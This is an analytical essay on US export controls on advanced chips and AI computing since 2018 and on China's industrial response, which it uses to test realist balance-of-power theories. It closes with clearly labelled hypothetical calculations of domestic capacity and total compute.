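# China's response to US chip and AI controls as a test of balance-of-power theory

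## The US controls and where China stood when they began

Since 2018 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced computer chips, to the machines that make them and, from November 2026, to chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. China has responded with state investment funds, domestic AI chips, recruitment drives for engineers and export controls on minerals that foreign industry needs. Realists, who explain what states do mainly by the distribution of power among them, expect a great power under pressure from a stronger rival to build up its own economic, technological and military capabilities. They call this internal balancing. The chip controls are a good test of this idea because the United States set them out in dated legal texts, and much of China's response can be seen in budgets, factories and published plans. The test is complicated, however, because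 China wanted its own chip industry well before Washington tried to stop it from building one.

### From design to finished accelerator

An AI accelerator is a chip for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend series. Engineers design it using electronic design automation (EDA) software to arrange billions of transistors, the microscopic switches that do the computing. The best-known accelerator designers, Nvidia and AMD, are American, and so are the leading EDA suppliers, Synopsys and Cadence. Nvidia and AMD own no chip plants, so they send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other firms. For the most advanced chips, that foundry is nearly always Taiwan's TSMC. TSMC makes 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Defiant Chip Strategy*.

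The foundry builds the circuit on a silicon wafer in layers. For each layer, it lays down a thin film, coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern of light onto it and etches away the unprotected parts. The industry grades the resulting chips by process node, a number in nanometers (billionths of a meter). The number once matched a dimension on the chip but is now a trade name for a generation of manufacturing. A smaller number means more transistors in the same area and less electricity per calculation. China's 7-nanometer processors are comparable to chips that TSMC released in 2018, DW reported in *China's chip ambitions shake up global tech industry* (2026). TSMC has since moved to 3 nanometers and below.

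Lithography, which projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer, is the step where China depends most on one foreign company. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers. A plant can draw lines much finer than the wavelength by exposing the same layer several times with shifted patterns, but every extra pass takes time and spoils more chips. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, at 13.5 nanometers, needs far fewer passes. Only ASML, of the Netherlands, sells EUV machines, and it has kept them from China since 2019. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Balancing the Ledger*, judged that this should in principle keep China from reaching the 2- and 3-nanometer nodes. It is less certain how advanced a chip China can make with the older machines. Burn J. Lin, a former TSMC vice president, said in October 2023 that SMIC, China's largest foundry, should be able to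 reach 5 nanometers with the equipment it already had.

The American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research sell tools for depositing and etching a chip's layers, and Japanese firms have a total or near-total monopoly on some kinds of chipmaking equipment. An AI accelerator sits idle if data reach it too slowly, so manufacturers place stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), beside the processor in the same package. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron make almost all HBM.

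If any of these suppliers refuses to sell, the whole production line can therefore stall, and the buyer has few alternatives. Most of the foreign suppliers also depend on American tools, software or parts, which gives Washington legal power over them.

### The Entity List and the foreign direct product rule

The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), keeps the Entity List. The list names foreign organizations that BIS considers involved, or likely to become involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Anyone who wants to ship a covered item to a listed organization needs a license, which BIS often refuses.

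A listing is much less restrictive than an embargo. BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to two listed companies, Huawei and SMIC, between November 2020 and April 2021 (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). Its guidance for SMIC restricted technology below the 10-nanometer node but required no license for technology at 14 nanometers and above. The list also covers only the organizations it names. In November 2020, Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a government-backed consortium. BIS did not list the new company, and Honor resumed working with American suppliers.

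The foreign direct product rule applies US controls to products made abroad if their maker used specified American technology, software or equipment. An ordinary export control would not cover a chip that Huawei designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan, because nothing leaves the United States. In May 2020, BIS widened the rule to cover chips for Huawei. TSMC's plants run on American tools, so TSMC then needed US permission to deliver those chips. BIS later extended the rule from one customer to whole classes of goods, first to advanced computing in 2022 and then to more chips and chipmaking equipment in 2024.

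### From ZTE to rented computing power

The measures began with telecommunications. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of network equipment and phones, as a penalty for breaking a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. Two years earlier, an analysis on the chip-industry site Design & Reuse had reported that US companies supplied 43 percent of the inputs for ZTE's handsets and network gear. Washington lifted the ban in July 2018. In May 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List, and that restriction remained in place.

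Until then, the controls had mostly targeted named firms. On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration extended them to China as a whole. BIS required licenses for advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and for the equipment to make advanced chips in China. It also restricted "U.S. persons" from supporting some kinds of chip production there (Caixin Global, 2025). Japan and the Netherlands agreed to parallel limits in January 2023. Japanese controls on 23 types of equipment took effect that July and Dutch licensing began in September, so Chinese buyers had months to stock up.

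Nvidia redesigned its products to stay under the thresholds. For the A800 and H800, it cut the speed at which chips exchange data from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. In October 2023 BIS restricted both models by basing the controls on a chip's total processing performance and its performance per unit of area. Within weeks Nvidia responded with the H20, which has fewer computing cores but fast memory and suits inference, which means running models that are already trained. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools to the controls and, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, put 140 more organizations on the Entity List. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, followed in January 2025, but the government never enforced it.

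The second Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the controls. In April 2025 it required a license for the H20, but by August it was approving sales again, with 15 percent of the proceeds going to the US government. In between, it imposed license requirements on EDA software and dropped them in July, after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. Some former US officials objected that Washington had until then refused to trade national-security decisions for commercial concessions.

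After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, a considerably stronger chip than the H20. In January 2026 Washington began to review applications one by one. It approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and charged a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States. In July 2026 the commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China or Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. But sales of licensed chips of the H200's generation then came to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 Nvidia disclosed that it had stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).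 The company gave no reason, but Beijing had by then restricted imports of the H200.

The newest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them abroad, for example in Malaysia. Exporters now need a license if they know that their chips will go into a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. That is roughly 760 H200s, based on Nvidia's published speeds. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a license. The rule also extends license requirements to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and it formally rescinds the AI Diffusion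 Rule.

McGuire (2026) wrote on December 5, in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that Congress was likely to pass three further measures by the end of the year. One would write the restrictions on Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips into law for at least 18 months. Another, the MATCH Act, would ban exports to China of all of ASML's immersion DUV machines, the most sophisticated lithography tools China can still buy.

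### National security or containment

Washington's official reason for the controls has stayed much the same throughout, which is to keep American technology from China's military, intelligence and surveillance services. A Commerce Department official said in October 2023 that Beijing was trying to divert civilian computing and AI technology to military supercomputers and to surveillance linked to human rights abuses. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of November 2026, lists more effective weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers. Biden officials described their approach as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies and normal trade in the rest.

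Beijing regards the controls as containment, a policy of limiting a rival's growth in power. Bradford, Li and Waxman write in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* that China sees the controls as an attempt to hold back both its economy and its armed forces. When American lawmakers moved to add three more chip measures to the annual defense bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

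American statements give the Chinese reading a good deal of support. The Congressional Research Service, citing a September 2022 speech by Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, describes the aims as sustaining the US lead in chips and AI and slowing China's development of competitive capabilities, "including in defense and intelligence", a wording that does not limit the aims to those two fields. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, published by CSIS, gives three strategic goals for the October 2022 controls: to impair Chinese AI by cutting off high-end chips, to stop China from making such chips and to stop it from making the machines that make them. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the latest rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI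 race".

The controls still leave a great deal of trade alone. China can buy much of the equipment for making older kinds of chip, and the November 2026 rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. But for the most advanced chips, there is hardly any line between military and civilian use. Bradford and colleagues point out that an American stealth fighter uses 90-nanometer chips about twenty years old, while a new phone may need 3-nanometer chips. Weapons themselves seldom need the newest chips, but large AI models do, and the same model can serve an army or a bank. Controls on a short list of goods can therefore hold back AI across a whole economy, whatever Washington intends. Calling the controls containment overstates how much trade Washington has cut off, but it fits the declared aim of keeping China behind.

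### What China had already begun

In June 2014, China's State Council, its cabinet, issued guidelines for a national chip industry that aimed for a world-leading position in every part of the supply chain by 2030. That September, the government set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, widely known as the Big Fund, which raised about $20 billion in its first round, according to Tiffert (2023). Made in China 2025, a plan for advanced manufacturing, followed in May 2015. It called on Chinese firms to lead in each step of chipmaking, from design through production to equipment and materials (Congressional Research Service, *"Made in China 2025" Industrial Policies*, 2022). It also set targets for China to meet 40 percent of its chip needs from domestic production by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025.

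All of this came three to four years before the ZTE ban. The US had some earlier controls on China. In 2015, for example, BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List over its work on supercomputers and related nuclear activities. But that was a narrow case, and the Big Fund was created before it. China had a clear commercial motive at the time, because its trade deficit in chips had more than doubled since 2005 and exceeded its bill for imported crude oil.

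Chinese policy also helped to provoke the US controls that it now appears to answer. The Congressional Research Service lists China's drive for a self-sufficient chip industry among the concerns behind the controls. The State Council had put that goal in writing before the controls began, so the controls alone cannot explain it.

The kind of self-reliance that China sought could have changed after 2018. The earlier policy relied on foreigners. In 2000 Hu Qili, then minister of information industry, dismissed development "behind closed doors" as hopeless, and for years afterward Beijing put most of its money into chip plants, assuming it could keep buying Western technology. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China grew from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021. Replacing American machines with Chinese ones is slower and far more expensive than building a Chinese plant that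 uses American machines.

Two questions therefore need separate answers. The first is whether China balanced, meaning that American pressure led it to raise or redirect its effort beyond what its 2014 and 2015 plans already promised. The second is whether the controls sped up the development of the capacity that Washington wanted to deny China. Either could be true without the other. China could spend heavily and still make fewer good chips than it would have made with free access to ASML's machines. Or Chinese toolmakers could thrive simply because their customers can no longer buy American tools, with little extra effort by the state.

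## What realist theories predict, and what would count against them

Realists agree that states must look after themselves because no world government protects them, but they disagree about what alarms a state enough to act. Some point to a rival's power, others to its intentions or to the fear of losing vital imports. The timing of China's effort can help test these views, because each implies a different date at which that effort should have picked up.

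### From anarchy to home-made chips

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, set out structural realism, or neorealism, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He starts from the absence of any authority above states, which realists call anarchy, though they don't mean general disorder. He then assumes that states want at least to survive. Since they can't rely on anyone else for protection, they have to protect themselves, which he calls self-help. Not every government will do this well. Waltz wrote in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that states may ignore the pressure to protect themselves but must expect to suffer for it, and that those that ignored it in the past were invaded, lost their autonomy or broke apart.

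A state that faces a stronger rival can build up its own strength or look for allies, which realists call external balancing. States that must rely on themselves have reason to prefer building up, because an ally may stay out of a war or change sides. Allies matter least to the largest powers. Waltz pointed out that the balance between the two superpowers barely changed when France left NATO's military command and when China broke with the Soviet bloc.

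Waltz counted economic growth as internal balancing, along with arms and better strategy, so a state fund for chip plants can qualify. *China as a Threat and Balancing Behavior* (Papageorgiou, Can and Vieira, 2024) quotes a stricter definition by the political scientist Colin Elman, which covers only policies designed to improve a state's ability to carry out military missions against another state. By that standard, a subsidy for phone chips is not balancing. The broader definition suits a technology with so many uses, but it is easy to apply too widely, because nearly every policy that makes a country richer also makes it stronger. Calling a policy balancing therefore requires some evidence that Beijing meant to counter the United States and not just to get rich.

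Competition also pushes states to copy one another, which realists call emulation. Waltz expected rivals to imitate whatever works for the most capable among them, because countries that keep inferior weapons or armies fall behind. For chips, this means China should try to reproduce the American-led supply chain, with its own equivalents of Nvidia, TSMC and, in time, ASML.

Waltz had a separate argument about trade. In *Neoclassical Realism and Its Critics* (2018), an exchange of letters with Rosato and others, Davide Fiammenghi finds in Waltz's work the hypothesis that states try to reduce their economic dependence on other countries, unless they are too small or too poor in resources to manage it. They can do this by making the goods at home or by gaining control of the places that supply them. When two countries trade, the one that needs the other's goods less can threaten to stop selling.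 Waltz thought that states are therefore reluctant to rely on goods that others could deny them in a crisis, if they have the means to avoid it.

Since 2018 the United States has denied China chip technology, and China can afford to develop its own. A structural realist would therefore expect China to spend heavily on its own chips, copy the leader's technology and accept higher costs to escape dependence.

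Waltz wrote that a disturbed balance of power will return, but that theory cannot tell us when. His theory explains the pressures on states and leaves their responses to theories of how governments work. This makes his view hard to refute, as his own forecasts show. He expected NATO to dwindle after the Cold War. When it grew instead, he attributed his mistake to underestimating "America's folly", not to a flaw in realism. He also expected Japan's reluctance to build nuclear weapons to fade along with memories of the Second World War. Japan has built none in the quarter century since, but a defender of Waltz can still answer that it will.

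The chip controls allow a more precise test because they took effect on known dates. Waltz came close to predicting their effect when he wrote that a leading power's effort to keep its dominance "stimulates some countries to work to overcome it".

### Power, threats and the fear of losing trade

Power alone does not explain some alignments well. After 1945 the United States was stronger than the Soviet Union, yet most of Western Europe sided with the Americans. Stephen Walt, another American realist, concluded that states balance against threats, and that power is only one part of a threat. Papageorgiou and colleagues list his four sources of threat: a state's total resources, its nearness, its capacity to attack and how aggressive others believe its intentions are. Walt declined to rank the four in advance.

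The American lead over China in total resources has been shrinking for decades, which by itself should have made Beijing less anxious. Beijing's view of American intentions could change much faster, and the ZTE ban of 2018, the Huawei listing of 2019 and the countrywide controls of October 2022 each gave Beijing a reason to revise it. Walt's theory therefore implies jumps in Chinese effort soon after those dates, while Waltz's implies a long build-up that could have begun well before them. But intentions are hard to measure, and Papageorgiou and colleagues consider them the least developed part of Walt's theory. It would be circular to infer Beijing's fear from its spending and then use that fear to explain the spending, so the evidence of fear has to come from elsewhere, such as internal documents and speeches.

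John Mearsheimer, the best-known offensive realist, expects China to build up its power whatever Washington does. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he argues that no state can be sure of another's future intentions, and that every great power has some ability to hurt the others. A great power is therefore safest when it dominates its own region, as the United States dominates the Western Hemisphere, and it will try to do so if it gets the chance. On this view, the chip controls are one episode in a contest that China's growth made unavoidable. If the United States had been friendlier, China would have had the same ambition and perhaps better chips. China's buildup should grow with its wealth, and US concessions should do little to slow it.

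Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, disagrees. He holds that a great power's behavior depends on whether it expects to keep its access to the goods and markets it needs. A country that trades heavily and expects the trade to last has much to lose from a quarrel. If it expects its suppliers to cut it off, its dependence becomes a reason to act before things get worse.

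The Independent Institute, an American think tank, describes one of Copeland's Cold War examples in a review of his book *A World Safe for Commerce* (2024). The 1972 US-Soviet trade deal led Moscow to pull back temporarily in Vietnam and to leave the diplomacy of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war to Washington. When domestic scandal kept the United States from delivering on trade, the Soviets stepped up their support in Vietnam, moved into several African countries and invaded Afghanistan. The sequence fits Copeland's theory, but the Soviet leadership had other reasons for each of those moves, and the example is weaker evidence because Copeland chose it himself.

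According to City Journal's *How Commerce Drives Foreign Policy*, Copeland's book traces the same concern with access to markets through American foreign policy since the Revolution. If Copeland is right about Americans, there is no reason to expect Chinese leaders to care less about access than Americans do.

Copeland's theory depends on what a state expects, so a chip license that Washington may revoke does not restore China's confidence. After Washington's reversals over Nvidia's H20 in 2025, a Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that American supply is unreliable, even while the chips are arriving. The theory therefore implies that China will seek substitutes even for goods it can still buy, and that relaxing the controls will slow the search only if Beijing thinks the change will last.

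Nuno Monteiro's *Theory of Unipolar Politics* argues that the United States can preserve its military lead only if it accommodates the economic growth of its main competitors, above all China. A country with nuclear weapons is already fairly safe from conquest, so it has little need to match American forces. But if Washington sets out to stunt that country's economy, the country gains a new reason to compete. The controls matter more in Monteiro's argument than in Waltz's, because in Monteiro's, economic containment is what turns a satisfied power into a challenger.

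### What a government can mobilize

Neoclassical realists accept Waltz's account of the outside pressure on a state, but also look inside the state to see what it can do in response. To build chip plants, a government has to find money and engineers, and persuade companies to buy inferior products while the makers learn.

In Jeffrey Taliaferro's version, a state's response to outside threats depends on what he calls state power, a government's ability to extract and mobilize resources from its own society. Institutions, nationalism and ideology determine how much state power a government has. A vulnerable state has good reason to imitate the leading powers or innovate to counter them, but a weak government may be unable to do either. The standard contrast is between Japan and China in the nineteenth century, when both came under pressure from Western navies. Japan's new Meiji government rebuilt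 its army and administration on European models within a generation, while the Qing court in China reformed piecemeal and lost a war to Japan in 1895.

Today's China looks more like Meiji Japan than like the Qing. It has a government that can direct banks and state companies, a strongly nationalist public and an official ideology that favors state planning. Taliaferro's theory would predict fast and expensive mobilization. It also allows for waste, since a state that can raise huge sums can also misspend them.

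Kevin Narizny, a critic of the school, objects that its members give priority to outside pressure but bring in domestic politics wherever it helps, with no consistent rule for when it should matter. Taliaferro, Steven Lobell and Norrin Ripsman reply, in the exchange with Fiammenghi and colleagues, that survival is a government's first goal but not its only one. Leaders can pursue wealth or ideology in calm periods, and in extreme cases they may even give up some national security for a time to stay in power. This is a sensible account of how governments behave, but Narizny's objection matters when testing it, because a theorist can attribute Chinese mobilization to American pressure and a failure to mobilize to Chinese politics. An analyst can avoid this problem by first judging China's state capacity from evidence other than chips, then checking whether the response matches.

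### The historical record

In *Balancing in Neorealism*, Parent and Rosato (2015) reviewed two centuries of great-power politics and found that great powers consistently armed in response to rivals and copied their military advances, but seldom formed alliances to restore a balance. In a 2018 letter, they reported that between 1816 and 1990 great powers responded promptly to others' build-ups and military innovations about 80 percent of the time. They found only six clear cases of external balancing in that period, five of them during wars.

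Those numbers are the best support realists have for expecting China to rely on itself. Early realists looked mainly for alliances as evidence of balancing, and critics who found few concluded that states do not balance. The numbers also support Parent and Rosato's view that both groups should have looked at how states build up their own strength.

The figures still do not apply neatly to chips. Parent and Rosato counted responses to a rival's arms and military innovations, not to a rival's refusal to sell something. A sample of great powers also overrepresents states that kept up, because a country that falls far enough behind stops being a great power, as Qing China would on most lists. Great powers did not respond promptly in one case in five, so China could be an exception even if the figures applied perfectly.

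Evidence from a longer span of history gives realism less support. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, examined eight cases spread over more than 2,000 years, all outside the modern European system and the global system that succeeded it. They found no general tendency toward balance, and in several cases one state conquered the rest. The companion volume, *The Balance of Power in World History* (edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth), includes Assyria, Rome and the Chinese kingdom of Qin, which conquered its last rivals in 221 BC. Threatened states often left the fighting to one another, or could not tell in time which neighbor was the most dangerous. Many also failed to copy the reforms that had made the conqueror strong, because those reforms would have harmed the interests of their own rulers and nobles too much.

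Separating effort from outcome resolves part of the conflict between these findings. Parent and Rosato mostly ask what states do, while Wohlforth and colleagues also ask how power ends up distributed. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon (2009) recommends separating theories of balancing, which concern behavior, from theories of power balances, which concern how evenly states share power. Balance-of-power theory proper combines the two, claiming that a rough balance is the normal condition of international politics. After reviewing four books on the subject, Nexon judged that the evidence against that claim was mounting and that realists could at best defend a weak form of it.

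Separating effort from success resolves only part of the conflict, because failing to copy a stronger rival is a failure of effort, and Wohlforth and colleagues found many such failures. But the states they studied had no statistical offices, spy satellites or trade press from which to learn what a rival was building, whereas China knows in detail what TSMC and Nvidia can do. The industrial great powers after 1816 are therefore a closer comparison for judging China's effort, though the longer history gives reason to doubt that effort will close the gap.

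### Whether catching up costs too much

Wohlforth and his Dartmouth colleague Stephen Brooks have made a stronger claim about the present. They argue that balancing works while a challenger can still catch up with the leading state. Beyond a certain lead, catching up would take so much effort for so long that it isn't worth attempting, and potential allies hope that someone else will take on the burden. In a 2023 article, quoted in the Cato Institute's reply, they still placed the United States "safely above China and far, far above every other country".

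Advanced chips are a nearly ideal case for this argument. A challenger has to master every step of the supply chain, each of which took specialized firms decades to develop, while the leaders keep improving. Spending more money can speed this up only to a limited extent.

The Cato reply accepts that the United States is still the most powerful country but denies that the world is unipolar, with only one great power. It argues that the indicators Brooks and Wohlforth prefer are evidence against unipolarity. Waltz had answered an earlier version of the unipolarity argument in 2000. He wrote that Wohlforth could be right that a new balance was a long way off without this counting against balance-of-power theory. He added that China would become a great power "even without trying very hard", as long as it stayed united and competently governed. He thought China could sustain growth of 7 to 9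 percent for another decade, a rate at which an economy doubles in eight to ten years.

For some time, events favored Brooks and Wohlforth. A contributor to *World Out of Balance* (2011), a symposium named after their book, criticized their policy advice but accepted that there was little evidence that powerful states were trying to overturn the American-led system. This is hard for structural realists to explain, because American dominance had by then lasted two decades. If China began to resist American technological power only after 2011, the power gap alone is unlikely to explain the change, because the gap had been wider before.

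Brooks and Wohlforth also set a high bar by asking whether any country can match the United States, when a country may want much less. Layne, a realist who disputes that American primacy can last, has used "leash-slipping" to describe states that build up so they can act without American permission, rather than to confront Washington directly. China could fall well short of TSMC and still make enough accelerators for its army and its most important companies. A lasting gap in chip quality would therefore support Brooks and Wohlforth on the outcome, but China could still have balanced against the United States.

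### Explanations that do not need a balance of power

Liberal theorists of international relations argue that countries that profit from trade with each other have reason to settle disputes, and that their exporters will press them to do so. On this view, China should bargain for access to American chips and buy them whenever it can. Waltz thought interdependence was a weak force, and often pointed out that Britain and Germany were each other's second-best customers when they went to war in 1914. A liberal can reply that the controls cut off trade, and that this loss, not the balance of power, explains Chinese self-reliance. That reply is close to Copeland's view, but unlike Copeland, liberals would expect Chinese firms to return to the better American chips once they are available again, and Beijing to let them. Beijing restricted imports of the H200, a chip that Washington had agreed to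 sell, which counts against the simple liberal view.

Other explanations focus on the Chinese Communist Party. Bradford and colleagues argue that the internal features of both countries drive the technology conflict in some ways and restrain it in others. Self-reliance was a Maoist slogan long before there were chip restrictions, and Xi Jinping, who became party leader in 2012, has made technology central to national security. The timing fits this explanation fairly well, since the chip guidelines followed in 2014. Tan and coauthors have also challenged structural explanations of Chinese policy.

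Very different governments have adopted similar policies, which is hard to explain by domestic politics alone. The United States, Japan and the European Union all subsidize chip plants, and none of them has a communist party in power. Taliaferro, Lobell and Ripsman criticize liberal theories on this ground, arguing that states with different regimes often make similar choices when they face similar circumstances abroad. Party ideology may explain the size of China's effort, or its use of state funds, better than it explains why China made the effort at all.

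Ordinary industrial policy is another possible explanation for China's chip drive. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan built their chip industries with heavy government help while they were under American protection, so a state can want a chip industry without facing an embargo. China had many industrial plans. Besides Made in China 2025, Papageorgiou and colleagues list three that came before the ZTE ban: the Internet Plus program and an action framework for big data, both from 2015, and a three-year plan for AI from 2016.

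Industrial policy and balancing are hard to tell apart because both produce the same factories. Japan's managed trade is economists' standard example of industrial policy, but Waltz cited it as a way of avoiding dependence, which makes it self-help in realist terms. One way to separate the two is to see whether a government keeps supporting domestic products that stay worse and more expensive than imports it can safely buy. It should eventually stop if it wants a profitable industry, but it will keep paying the difference if it is balancing, because its aim is security. This test is imperfect because infant industries also lose money for years before they become profitable.

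### Which side is balancing

Using data from 2017 to 2023, Papageorgiou and colleagues apply Walt's theory to the United States and its partners and treat China's technological rise as the threat, reversing the usual account in which China reacts to American power. In their analysis, China's resources in AI, quantum computing and big data represent its total power, its policy of sharing technology between civilian firms and the armed forces represents its capacity to attack, and its cyberattacks and espionage represent its intentions. They argue that distance has largely stopped mattering because a cyberattack can come from anywhere. They interpret Western bans, export controls and joint declarations as external balancing that has gradually grown stronger.

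Their study is a first check of whether the theory is plausible in this field, not a full test, and it treats some measures as balancing even though they aim to weaken a rival rather than strengthen the state that adopts them. Still, the reversal matters in practice because, if both governments see themselves as defending against the other, each can cite the other's last move as its reason for acting. Chinese industrial plans alarmed Washington, the controls that followed alarmed Beijing, and Chinese spending after 2018 could be part of those plans or a response to the controls. A rise in that spending alone therefore cannot show who was responding to whom.

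### Observable tests

A rise in Chinese effort is therefore weak evidence, since almost every theory here allows for it. The relevant test is whether effort rose above the path China had set in 2014 and 2015. Imitation does not separate the theories well either, because a commercial latecomer copies the leader as readily as a threatened state does. A preference for self-reliance over allies has the same problem, since China has no ally that could supply an EUV machine.

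The timing and persistence of China's effort are stronger evidence. A jump in effort after American measures would support Walt's and Copeland's theories over Mearsheimer's, and over ordinary industrial policy as an explanation. It would count against Walt and Copeland if the effort continued at the same pace while the US relaxed its controls and Beijing believed the relaxation was real. This second test is hard to carry out because Washington has seldom offered a relaxation that anyone could believe in for long.

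| Explanation | Does effort rise, and when? | If US pressure eases | Does China copy the leader? | Own effort or allies? | Does the gap close? | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural realism (Waltz) | Yes, under a lasting power gap, possibly before 2018 | Continues while the gap remains | Yes | Own effort | Eventually, no date given | China stays dependent for decades though it could afford not to |
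| Balance of threat (Walt) | Yes, after hostile US acts | Slackens if Beijing sees better intentions | No firm prediction | Either, with more attention to allies | No firm prediction | Effort ignores sharp changes in perceived threat |
| Offensive realism (Mearsheimer) | Yes, as China grows richer | Continues | Yes | Mainly own effort | China tries to overtake | China stops short though it could go further |
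| Trade expectations (Copeland) | Yes, when Beijing expects a lasting cutoff | Slackens if Beijing trusts the change | No firm prediction | Own effort and other suppliers | No firm prediction | Effort ignores changes in expected access |
| Neoclassical realism (Taliaferro) | Yes, if the state can mobilize | Depends on domestic politics | Yes, if the state is capable | Mainly own effort | Depends on state capacity | A capable, nationalist state under heavy pressure barely responds |
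| Prohibitive cost (Brooks and Wohlforth) | Little, or only partial | Little change | Only in part | Neither on a large scale | Not for a long time | China catches up quickly at a bearable cost |
| Liberal interdependence | Mainly when trade breaks down | Falls as trade resumes | Where it pays | Trading partners | Secondary to trade | China rejects better imports that it could safely rely on |
| Party ideology and Xi | Yes, with changes of leader and doctrine | Continues under the same leadership | Selectively | Own effort | No firm prediction | Effort follows US measures and not Chinese politics |
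| Industrial policy | Yes, with plans and market openings | Continues while it promises to pay | Yes | Foreign partners welcome | Depends on the market | China keeps paying for substitutes with no commercial prospect |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Xi may have wanted self-reliance from the start and found it far easier to fund after the Huawei listing. The table is most useful where two rows have opposite answers to the same question.

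### If China would have balanced anyway

Structural realism in its strictest form undermines a realist argument that critics of the controls often make, that a great power denied a technology will build its own. If the power gap alone drove Beijing, China would have put the same money into the same plants with or without the controls. That would support Waltz's theory, but it would also mean that the controls provoked no additional effort, and the claim that they backfired would lose its main support.

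The claim fits Walt's and Copeland's theories better, because on both the controls changed what Beijing feared and therefore what it did. Waltz's remark that dominance stimulates resistance also leaves some room for the claim. But anyone who relies on that remark has to show that China made an effort it would not have made without the controls, and evidence that China was always going to balance does not show this. Scholars can only estimate what China would have done without the controls, for example from its earlier plans or from the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc, which *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares with today's controls.

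Extra Chinese spending on chips would not by itself show that the controls had backfired. In an invented example, China would have spent $100 billion on chips without the controls and spends $150 billion with them. Beijing has clearly balanced in response to American pressure. But if its plants, without the best foreign machines, turn out half as many good chips per dollar, China gets only the output that $75 billion would have bought before. It would have to spend more than $200 billion to end up with more chips than it would have had without the controls. That threshold could fall over time as Chinese toolmakers gain practice and output per dollar recovers.

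China's early start supports Waltz's and Mearsheimer's theories, and also the view that China's response is only industrial policy. It weakens the claim that the controls backfired.

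## When denying technology speeds up a rival: models and earlier embargoes

The controls backfired only if they led Chinese firms to build something they would otherwise have built later or not at all. This could happen in chip plants. An unreliable etching machine can ruin months of production, so plant managers prefer an American model that already works in dozens of other plants. A Chinese company with a rival machine therefore sells few of them and learns little about how they fail in daily use. If Washington bans exports of the American machine, the plant has to try the Chinese one. The Chinese company then gains a paying customer and regular reports of faults. It also has more reason to spend on improving its machine, because plants will now buy a better one.

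A ban helps companies that compete with the banned product and hurts companies that use it. A Chinese chip plant that loses a good foreign machine will make fewer good chips until the Chinese replacement improves. Huawei has been both helped and hurt, because the controls on Nvidia weakened its strongest competitor in AI accelerators, while the controls on TSMC took away its best manufacturer. Chinese toolmakers that gain customers can also lose foreign parts, and the 2022 limits on "U.S. persons" cut some Chinese plants off from American specialists.

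*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that the chip controls would strengthen China's economic incentive to build a supply chain free of American technology, but that building one would be extremely hard. The controls could also slow the United States, since American firms that lose Chinese customers have less money for research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a CSIS report that raised concerns about Chinese firms designing American parts out of their products, and another CSIS study that found no harm to innovation across thirty firms. On the second study's evidence, any narrowing of the gap would have to come from faster Chinese progress.

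### Two ways to measure the effect

Controls can raise China's domestic capacity, which is what it can make with its own firms and tools, and at the same time lower its available compute, which is all the AI computing power its developers can use, whether bought at home, imported or rented abroad. People who say the controls backfired often point to domestic capacity, while those who say they work often point to available compute.

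In an invented example, China imports 90 units of computing power a year and makes 10. Without controls, both amounts grow by 20 percent a year. With controls, imports drop to 30 and stay there, while domestic output, now free of most foreign competition, grows by 50 percent a year.

| Year | Home output without controls | Home output with controls | Total supply without controls | Total supply with controls |
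|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 40 |
| 1 | 12 | 15 | 120 | 45 |
| 5 | 25 | 76 | 249 | 106 |
| 10 | 62 | 577 | 619 | 607 |
| 11 | 74 | 865 | 743 | 895 |

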